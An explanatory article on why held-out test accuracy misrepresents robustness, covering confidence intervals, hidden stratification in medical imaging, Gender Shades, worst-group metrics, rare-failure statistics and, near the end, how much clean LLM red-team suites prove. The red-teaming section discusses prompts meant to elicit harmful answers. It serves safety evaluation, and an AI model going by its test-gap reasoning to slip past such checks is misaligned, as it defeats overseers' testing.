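# Why held-out test sets give a misleading picture of machine learning robustness

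## What does a held-out test set measure?

A held-out test set is a collection of labelled examples that the developers of a machine learning model keep out of its training and use to score the finished model. Each example pairs an input, such as a medical scan, with a label that records the right answer, such as whether the scan shows a tumour. The usual score, accuracy, is the share of examples on which the model's output matches the label. For decades, accuracy has been the main evidence that a model works, and researchers use it to rank methods. Many people also treat it as a sign of robustness, meaning roughly that the model will keep working when conditions are harder or stranger than expected, but accuracy on the test set is not enough to show this.

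### Training, validation and test data

Developers usually split their labelled examples into three parts. They fit the model's parameters to the training data and use the validation data to make the remaining choices, such as the size of the model or which of several candidates to keep. They don't use the test data until those choices are final. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) applied this rule strictly. It froze its rankings of candidate models before testing a preset list of finalists, once each, on the held-out patient records.

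The statistical account of what this achieves starts from a probability distribution P over pairs of an input x and a label y. Nobody knows P in full. It stands for whatever process produces the data, such as patients arriving at a particular hospital, and the standard assumption is that training, validation and test examples are all independent draws from it. Data that come from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution*. A loss function ℓ scores each single prediction; the simplest one gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected error (or risk) of a model f is its average loss over P:

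$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

With the right-or-wrong loss, this is simply the probability that the model errs on the next example from P. The test set supplies an estimate of it, the mean loss over n test examples:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

As Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) point out in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, this estimate is unbiased at any sample size. It may be too high or too low on a given test set, but over many test sets it averages to R_P(f). The error on the training data lacks this property, because training has already adjusted f to those examples.

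According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score can be read as an expected error only if the test data are independent of the model, are independent samples from one distribution, and are numerous enough. The first condition is easy to violate by accident. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, cites CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Once researchers removed the duplicates, model performance fell by as much as 14% in relative terms.

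Reusing a test set can also make its scores misleading, because a researcher who tries many models and keeps the best has fitted the choice of model to the test data. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) shows how large this effect can be in principle. If k classifiers guess at random on a two-class problem, and those that beat 50% on a test set of n examples then vote on each answer, the vote is still right only half the time on new data. Yet its test error falls below one half by an amount of order √(k/n). If the k models had been fixed before anyone saw a test score, the largest gap between test error and true error would be only about √((log k)/n). For a thousand models and ten thousand test examples, ignoring constants, the gap is 0.32 with voting and 0.03 with fixed models. Overfitting has been much smaller in practice. Liao and colleagues report little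 or none after as much as a decade of reuse on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 public competitions, though their evidence is mostly from classification. Test-set reuse is therefore a poor general explanation of why good scores mislead about robustness.

The assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution deserves more suspicion, because developers often impose it themselves. In 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs scanned capital letters and digits written by 50 people, 1,800 characters in all. Woody Bledsoe, who received a copy, used 40 writers for training and 10 for testing, which Hardt and Recht think may be the first train-test split. His test set contained 360 characters from only ten writers. If one writer forms letters oddly, the model may misclassify all 36 of that person's test characters, so a formula that treats the characters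 as 360 independent draws will overstate how precisely the test measures performance on a new writer.

The digits in MNIST, the best-known set of handwritten digits, originally came from two groups of people. Two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau wrote the training digits, and five hundred high school students wrote the test digits. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups and split them again, so that the training and test digits came from the same population, as standard practice requires. As a result, the test no longer measures one kind of robustness, which is how well a model trained on the employees' handwriting can read the students'.

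### One hundred errors in ten thousand

Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 test examples wrong. The estimated error is 1%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0995 \text{ percentage points,}$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval from 0.80% to 1.20%. The exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson, which does without the normal approximation, moves both ends up by one or two hundredths of a point.

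The 95% means that if someone repeatedly drew fresh sets of 10,000 examples from P, scored this same model on each set and computed the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain R_P(f). The interval therefore accounts only for chance variation in which examples end up in the test set. The kidney disease researchers note this limit for their own exact intervals, which treat the fitted model as fixed and leave out the uncertainty from developing and selecting it.

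Training the same kind of model again, on another sample or from another random starting point, would produce a different f with a different expected error. Eve and colleagues distinguish this instability of training from the noise of a finite test set. A hospital installing one particular model needs that model's expected error, but a researcher judging a training method needs the average over many training runs, which a single split estimates poorly. The usual remedy is cross-validation, which repeats the split, the training and the scoring several times and averages the results. In Eve and colleagues' experiments on real data, 20 splits reduced the evaluation noise as much as using a test set up to about 11 times larger. But all the splits come from one dataset, so adding more of them never brings in a case from outside P.

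The interval would run from 0.80% to 1.20% even if P differed from the data the model will see in deployment. It also doesn't account for wrong labels or for which hundred examples the model got wrong.

### Why the field adopted it

Within these limits the test is very good at two jobs. It catches overfitting, in which a model captures accidents of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. A lookup table that stores every training example has a training error of zero and no answer for anything new; the training score would put it first and the test score would put it last. The test also compares training methods on equal terms, because every method faces the same examples under the same rule of scoring. An MNIST leaderboard from February 1999 listed a plain linear classifier at 12.0% error and LeNet-5, an early neural network for images, at 0.8%. Nobody needs a theory of vision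 to see which is better at that task. (The leaderboard also had a "boosted" LeNet-4 at 0.7%, a lead of about ten images in 10,000. If the two networks disagreed on only those ten, the lead is probably real; if they disagreed on sixty, split 35 to 25, chance explains it well enough.)

Testing has not always meant this. Researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a history of language processing, remember early systems as toy demonstrations, for which the performance metric was "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." In the 1980s several groups tried to do better, and their proposals were broader than a plain error rate. Guida and Mauri (1984), in *A Formal Basis for Performance Evaluation of Natural Language Understanding Systems*, defined the performance of a system as

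$$\pi = \frac{\sum_e \mu(e)\,\rho(e)}{\sum_e \rho(e)}$$

where e runs over expressions of the language, μ(e) grades from 0 to 1 how badly the system misunderstands e, and ρ(e) is the importance of understanding it. Grade every mistake as 1, set importance equal to frequency of use, and π becomes the expected error defined above. That was one option among several. They also suggested grading a wrong reading as worse than a failure to answer, and weighting expressions by their complexity. For the test material they allowed random samples as well as samples built to probe one ability. Their later paper, *Evaluation of natural language processing systems* (1986), combined the two, as Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*: a random sample to check a system's grasp of concepts, and sets of differently worded sentences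 with the same meaning to check its grasp of language.

Others wrote their test material entirely by hand. Hewlett-Packard presented a suite of English syntax tests in 1987. Read, Quilici and colleagues (1988), in *Evaluating Natural Language Systems*, thought it very limited, since a parser might pass one example of a construction and fail on a very similar sentence. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues (1996), in *TSNLP*, built suites of roughly 5,000 items each for English, French and German, with nearly two thirds of the items deliberately ungrammatical. The French suite showed that a commercial grammar checker handled agreement well, failed on complementation (which objects a verb or adjective takes) and often accepted ill-formed sentences. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences. Lehmann and colleagues regarded such suites as a complement to collections of naturally occurring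 text, which reflect real usage.

The statistical tradition came from speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories dismissed work in that field as "an experience, not an experiment". From 1972, Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM answered this criticism by comparing algorithms on stable training and test sets with an automatically calculated metric. Liberman (2010) recounts in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* that Charles Wayne adopted this method in 1986 for a speech programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and made competing groups share the same task, metric and data. The practice spread slowly at first. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), the report of a December 1988 meeting, still found little agreement about training and test sets. Then statistical models displaced hand-written rules, and the researchers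 interviewed for the 2023 history place the rise of benchmarks in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Rostamzadeh and colleagues regard the narrowing of evaluation to held-out test sets as arguably a side effect of that success.

Liberman credits the shared test with persuading sceptical funders, lowering the barrier for newcomers, giving researchers common goals and offering proof of gradual progress. These are advantages in managing research, and none of them concerns how a system behaves outside the shared task.

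### Three meanings of robustness

People who call a model robust may mean any of three properties. The first is stability under distribution shift, which means the model loses little accuracy when its data come from some distribution Q other than P. The second is resistance to chosen inputs, which means the model still performs well when someone searches for inputs that break it. The third is the absence of rare severe failures, the kind that would make an engineer withdraw a product however seldom they occur. These properties are separate. For example, a model that guesses at random loses no accuracy when its inputs change, but it would be unsafe for driving a car.

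Distribution shift takes several forms. Covariate shift changes how often different inputs occur but not the correct answer for each input, as when a model trained to read office workers' handwritten digits is used on teenagers' digits. Label shift changes how common each answer is but not what the examples of each answer look like, as when a diagnostic model moves from a specialist clinic to mass screening, where far fewer people have the disease. Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input, as when a tax office revises which expenses are deductible.

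A high test score guarantees none of the three kinds of robustness. Suppose the model with 1% error classifies street photographs, and night scenes make up 2% of P and account for all its errors. It is then wrong on half of all night scenes. If a city uses the same model on photographs that are 80% night scenes, the error will be 40%. A low test error still offers some protection, because if no kind of example is more than c times as common under Q as under P, then R_Q(f) ≤ c·R_P(f). Here night scenes are 40 times as common under Q, so the bound is 40%, which equals the city's error. If Q includes examples that P never produces, c is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

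An adversary who can choose the inputs needs only one photograph that the classifier gets wrong, and can find one in two attempts on average by submitting night scenes. The adversary can also submit images that a camera would never produce. R_P(f) gives no weight to inputs that have probability zero under P, so a model with an expected error of exactly zero could still misclassify all of them, including images altered pixel by pixel to cause an error.

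Test accuracy can give a misleading picture of rare, severe failures even when the inputs do not change. Rostamzadeh and colleagues contrast a driving system that misjudges a can in the road with one that misjudges a pedestrian. If each system errs on 1% of the same test images, their accuracy is the same, because the right-or-wrong loss is 1 for either error. Accuracy also weights every example equally, so a small group of cases has little effect on it, and a sufficiently rare failure may not occur in the test set at all.

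## How can serious failures disappear inside a good average?

The average over a test set is also an average over every group of examples inside it. Suppose the distribution P splits into groups that do not overlap, such as day scenes and night scenes. Write π_g for the share of the data in group g, and R_g(f) for the expected error of model f within that group. As Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, set out, the overall expected error is then

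$$R_P(f) = \sum_g \pi_g\, R_g(f)$$

A group affects the overall error rate in proportion to its share of the data, π_g. If the error rate on the group rises by ten percentage points, the overall error rate rises by ten points times π_g. For a group that makes up half a percent of the data, that is 0.05 points, and a model that fails on every member of the group loses only half a point of accuracy.

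### Two models and fifty pedestrians

Suppose a test set has 10,000 driving images, 50 of which show a pedestrian at night. An error on one of those 50 means the model missed the pedestrian.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 50 night pedestrians | 50 (100%) | 1 (2%) |
| Errors on the other 9,950 images | 50 (0.5%) | 109 (1.1%) |
| All errors | 100 | 110 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% |
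| Total cost, at 1,000 per missed pedestrian and 1 per other error | 50,050 | 1,109 |

A has the higher accuracy, so a developer who chose on accuracy alone would install a model that misses every pedestrian after dark. A's lead is also weak evidence that it is more accurate. The two models must disagree on at least 108 images, and if they disagree on exactly 108, A is right on 59 of them and B on 49, a split that could easily arise by chance. Chance does not explain why A missed 50 pedestrians and B missed only one.

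Accuracy is misleading here for two separate reasons, because it weights all examples equally and all errors equally. A tester can correct the first problem without judging how harmful each error is, by averaging the two groups' error rates as if the groups were the same size. A's error is then 50.3% and B's is 1.5%.

Correcting the equal weighting of errors requires judging how much harm each error does. Cost-weighted error is the mean test loss with a cost c(x, y, f(x)) in place of the right-or-wrong loss. The cost is zero for a right answer and otherwise depends on what the model got wrong. The importance weights that Guida and Mauri proposed in 1984 served much the same purpose. Nobody can defend the figure of 1,000 exactly, but it hardly matters in this example, because B has the lower total whenever the cost of a missed pedestrian is more than about 1.2 times that of any other error.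 A bigger problem is that the total depends on very few images. If two of B's 110 errors had been missed pedestrians, its total would have been 2,108, nearly double.

Reweighting groups cannot replace weighting errors by harm, or vice versa. Reweighting groups doesn't separate harmful errors from harmless ones when both occur on the same kind of image. For example, a car will probably still brake if its software mistakes a pedestrian at night for a cyclist, but not if it mistakes the pedestrian for a shadow. If every error is equally harmful, weighting by harm won't show that one group of people bears most of them.

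### Hidden stratification

Both problems occurred together in a real case from medical imaging. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied an existing model for CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They had a radiologist review the model's mistakes, and many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. A radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain" so that the team could score the two kinds separately.

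The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen scan with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

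Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, where one label covers several distinct kinds of case that nobody has marked. They also found it in a much stronger model, a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. It caught only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 that the radiologist classed as subtle. Cervical fractures were 13% of the cases but, at those rates, roughly 60% of the misses.

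A large gap is not always serious. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because degenerative disease is rarely an urgent or surprising finding. The original labels marked only 60% of such cases as abnormal, perhaps because radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports.

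A good average does not always conceal a bad group. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues, including Oakden-Rayner, repeated the pneumothorax test on a commercial chest X-ray system. The AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, and the system did not do meaningfully worse on any subgroup than on the test set as a whole. They had to score the subgroups to find this out, because the overall AUC does not show how performance differs between them.

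### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial services that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru judged existing test sets too unbalanced, so they built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. They ran the services in April and May 2017.

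| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft error | Face++ error | IBM error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

For Microsoft and IBM, multiplying each group's share of the faces by its error rate and adding the results gives the overall error rate. For Face++, the same calculation with the published numbers gives 9.2%, not the overall figure of 10.0%. Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors, depending on the service.

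The overall error also depends on which faces are in the test set. In IJB-A, a US government test set of the time, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. With that mix and the same error in each group, the formula gives an overall error of 2.2% for Microsoft and 5.1% for IBM, less than half of what Buolamwini and Gebru measured. The actual errors on IJB-A would probably be higher, because its photographs are less uniform than parliamentary portraits.

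Splitting the faces by gender or skin color alone would have revealed only part of the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% on women and 12.9% on darker-skinned people, but 20.8% on darker-skinned women. Poor photographs from some of the parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru separately checked the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent picture quality and represented both skin groups well. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

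These figures describe products from 2017. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that a 2019 follow-up audit found the companies named in *Gender Shades* had substantially narrowed their gaps. That same year, the US standards agency NIST still found that false positive rates in face recognition differed by orders of magnitude between demographic groups.

### Summing up a breakdown in one number

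A table of group scores is awkward for ranking models, and researchers have looked for a single number that keeps the bad news in view. The commonest is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_g \big(1 - R_g(f)\big)$$

In the driving example it is 0% for A and 98% for B.

With real data, changing a model can raise its worst-group accuracy while lowering its average accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues trained a model in the ordinary way on CheXpert, another large set of chest X-rays. It was right on 88.6% of the test cases overall but only 41.7% in its worst group. They adjusted it by fitting a small correction to the features on which its errors clustered. Worst-group accuracy rose to 75.3% and the average fell to 79.6%. A hospital that chose by the average would reject the adjusted model. That could be the right choice if the nine-point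 drop came from serious misdiagnoses, because worst-group accuracy still counts all errors alike and ignores every group except one.

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, proposed a number that takes in all the parts of a test. They call it Harmony, and it measures how evenly a language model's performance is spread over a benchmark (a standard public test). They first divide the benchmark into k parts by clustering questions on which the model's output probabilities look alike. Let w_i be the share of questions in part i, a_i the accuracy on it, and μ the overall accuracy. Each part then receives a weight that is large if the part is large and its accuracy is close to the average:

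$$p_i = \frac{w_i\, e^{-((a_i-\mu)/b)^2}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-((a_j-\mu)/b)^2}}$$

The bandwidth b determines what counts as close. It grows with the typical spread of the a_i and is never less than 0.02. Harmony is the normalised entropy of these weights,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

which is 1 if all the weights are equal and approaches 0 if one part has nearly all the weight.

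When the driving images are split into night pedestrians and everything else, Harmony is 0.010 for model A and 0.038 for model B. This ranks the models correctly, but both values are close to zero, and even a model equally accurate on both parts would reach only 0.045 because one part contains 99.5% of the images. A low Harmony can therefore mean that the model's accuracy differs between the parts or only that the parts differ in size, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues intend it to reflect both.

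A high Harmony value doesn't rule out a serious failure either. On a set of college physics questions, Qwen3-8B had a Harmony of 0.815, but its accuracy ranged from 100% on solid-state physics to 17.6% on physical phenomena and their applications. (Judging by the percentages, that second part had 17 questions, of which the model got three right.) The formula gives very little weight to a part far from the average, so when the other parts have similar accuracy, one bad part lowers the entropy only modestly.

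Harmony is better at showing when an average depends on the mix of questions in the test. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed it for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed some questions that were too similar to one another. Accuracy often shifted significantly on benchmarks with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which asks about medical research, and stayed fairly stable on those with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ. At first they removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which alone could have caused the difference, but the difference persisted when they removed the same fraction from each benchmark. They recommend reporting Harmony next to accuracy to supplement the scores on the individual parts.

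### Groups that nobody recorded

The obvious fix is to report a separate score for each group. But this requires knowing which groups matter and labelling the test examples by group, and CXR14 had no labels for chest drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important subsets in advance, but they will miss any they don't think of. An expert can review the model's errors, as the radiologist did, but may not notice a rare subset. Software can also cluster the images and look for clusters with many errors. Clustering worked well on CXR14, where drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On MURA, the clusters contained nearly the same proportions of the subsets the team was looking for.

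Clustering has since become more capable. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied it to chest X-rays with 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex and other illnesses. They grouped the images by general visual features and by the classifier's predictions, without using the true labels. Accuracy was around 90% in most groups but below 60% in some. Breaking the results down by the recorded attributes exposed no group that weak, and the groups found by clustering did not match sex, age or ethnicity.

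Their most dramatic result, a group of 738 skin lesion images on which accuracy was 5%, needs more caution. Only 17 of those lesions were malignant, so nearly all of the roughly 700 errors must have been false alarms, which are a real weakness but a different one from missed cancers. Because the clustering used the classifier's predictions, it may largely have grouped images that the classifier had labelled malignant, and most such labels are wrong when cancer is rare.

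Other recent work looks for failures tied to factors that hospitals and auditors seldom record. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) observes that clinically relevant failures do not always correspond to the data developers have. *CIFA* (2026) extends face audits from race, age and gender to combinations of these with the context of the picture. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clusters built from a network's internal features may miss failures caused by irrelevant variation, such as small differences in how a scanner acquired an image, because training pushes deep networks to ignore such variation.

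An incomplete list of groups is also a problem for training. Group DRO trains a model to minimise its largest error over a list of known groups. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that any full set of groups contains at least one whose omission leads to one of two cases. Either ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so Group DRO offers no improvement, or some model that is optimal for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group suffers, and the experimental results were mixed. In a test on toxic online comments, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy over all the identity groups from 48.0% to between 62.9% and 66.7%, even though the developers knew only one identity group at a time. On records of heart patients, a related method called IRM, tuned with only the age groups known, had a worst-group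 accuracy of 44.8%, compared with 91.1% for ordinary training.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several such repairs under conditions closer to practice, with little data and very small minority groups. Labelling the groups by hand is often infeasible, and the automatic tool used in the study worked poorly when the groups were very unequal in size. Even with correct labels, the validation data contained too few minority examples to choose reliably between models.

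### Small groups and many combinations

Model B missed one of 50 night pedestrians, an error of 2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one pedestrian in 2,000 to one in ten. B's interval for all 10,000 images is much narrower, about 0.9% to 1.3%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that estimates for minority groups can vary greatly even when the dataset is large, and that auditors who ignore this both raise false alarms and overlook real harm.

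The bootstrap, a popular way to estimate uncertainty, randomly resamples the test examples many times and measures how much the score varies, but it cannot make up for missing data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that in small groups the bootstrap tends to give intervals that are off-centre and too narrow, and recommends a Bayesian method whenever a count falls to single digits.

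*Gender Shades* showed that combinations of features matter, but *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as night, rain and glare, give 1,024 combinations. Suppose a test set has ten images of each, and a model's true error rate is exactly 1% on every combination. By chance alone, about four of the 1,024 groups will contain two or more errors, so the measured worst-group accuracy will almost certainly be 80% or lower, even though the model is equally accurate on every group.

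The standard protection against such false alarms is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold for statistical significance by the number of comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it to patient groups. In the driving example, a group of ten images would need four errors, rather than two, to stand out from the 1% average. Testers would then miss a group with a true error rate of 20% about seven times in eight. They can choose whether to have more false alarms or more missed groups, but with ten images per group they cannot avoid both. When there are many combinations to check, the statistical toolbox *meval* (2025) ranks groups by both the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it, which helps an auditor decide which groups to examine first.

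*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved, rather than as fair, if it is too small to show a significant gap. Auditors should publish the group's size, its interval and the smallest gap they could have detected with that sample. They can then collect more examples or merge the group with similar ones. If they suspect harm and can do neither, the paper advises using other evidence, such as how the decision procedure works and which features it uses.

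## How many test examples does it take to see a rare failure?

A test set with too few examples can miss a rare failure, even if its labels are correct and its examples are drawn independently from the same distribution the model will meet in use. The rarer the failure, the more examples the test set needs.

### The chance of seeing nothing

Let p be the probability that the model fails on one example. It gets through that example with probability 1 − p, and because the draws are independent, it gets through all n of them with probability

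$$\Pr(\text{no failures in } n) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

A model that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has a 59% chance of passing a 520-item test without a single failure. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, the chance is 95%, and the tester needs 29,956 items to bring that chance below 5%.

A tester who has just seen no failures wants to know which failure rates are still plausible. Setting the chance of a clean result to 5% and solving for p gives

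$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*: after no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 520 items the bound is 0.57%, or one in 174. Any model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. A model that never fails gets the same bound, so the figure reflects the size of the test as much as the quality of the model. If the test contains one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

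The same formula applies after release, when n is usually far larger. If a model fails once in a million uses and people use it a million times, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 63\%$$

If a model fails on average once in a million uses, the chance of seeing at least one failure in three million uses is 95%. A test of 10,000 items would contain no failure 99% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a model will fail less than once, on average, in N uses, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. Forecasting from milder failures and oversampling dangerous cases can reduce that number, but both need further assumptions.

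### What a clean safety test supports

Companies that release language models often publish the results of red-team tests, in which testers send prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out what we can conclude when such a test produces no harmful answers. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security vendor, and may have a commercial interest in how companies test their models. But anyone can check the mathematics, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new, crediting the rule of three to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

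The analysis compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives harmful answers at rate p; under the other, at half that rate, since a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. A clean test is likelier if the lower rate is true, and it multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

AdvBench, a widely used suite, has 520 prompts. With that many prompts and a higher rate of 1%, Λ₀ is 0.07, so a reader who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the higher rate is 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%.

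The table gives the number of independent prompts that a tester needs for each of four standards.

| Standard for a clean result | p = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds on the higher rate halve | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with harm rate p passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds on the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
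| Odds on the higher rate fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require the hundredfold reduction. If the harm rate is below about one in 72,000, a clean result on at most 100,000 independent prompts can't even halve the odds. For harms that may be this rare, Kaur recommends relying on other evidence instead of building larger test suites. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

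Kaur then audited eight published suites, the largest with 2,100 items. Seven have at least 299 items, so a clean result on any of them would be good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 items needed for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench 59% of the time and the 313-prompt StrongREJECT 73% of the time.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting it ranges from 15% to 59%. These calculations use only the size of each suite and assumed harm rates. Two of the eight are not meant to draw out harmful answers, since XSTest counts needless refusals and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore checks sample sizes and does not rank the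 suites by quality.

The paper also argues against dismissing safety tests. If a harm is common, not seeing it in even a modest test is strong evidence, and 458 clean prompts are enough for a tenfold shift when the higher rate is 1%. Kaur calculates that a clean run of 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence at that rate as a run with one harmful answer. Both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would give about five harmful answers in 520 and a model with half that rate would give between two and three. Kaur notes that one harmful answer begins to count against the model only when the higher rate is below roughly one in 375. Below one in 750, it is stronger evidence against the model than a clean run is in its favour, and at one in 10,000 it is about 26 times as strong.

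A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also shows that the model can give such an answer, a possibility that clean results leave open.

Skilled testers can learn more from each attempt than they would from a prompt on a fixed list. Kaur supposes, for illustration, that an expert's campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the same reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would not change the odds, so testers need to measure both rates. They can measure the rate for unsafe models by trying the campaign on a model already known to be unsafe, but according to Kaur almost no laboratory reports the result.

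### Related prompts

All these figures count independent trials, but the prompts in a suite are often variations on a small number of templates, and so are related in the same way as the characters from one writer in Bledsoe's test. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the correlation is 0.1, 520 prompts have an effective sample size of 274 with families of ten and 153 with families of 25.

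Using 274 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test from 0.57% to about 1.1%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough guide, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, not the probability of seeing zero failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family, gives a bound of 0.82% for the same example. With either method, the clean result is weaker evidence than it would seem from the raw count. By the same reasoning, a hundred prompts from an expert who chooses each one based on the previous answer count as one trial.

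Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model shows how unclear a published count can be. Kaur recounts that testers used 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal for four of them. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce such a response. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report does not give the number of harmful ones. The rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive individual responses, but nobody can calculate it from the published figures. In nine such reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and no information about how much the results depended on one another.

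### One failure in a billion hours

Safety engineers faced this problem decades earlier, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

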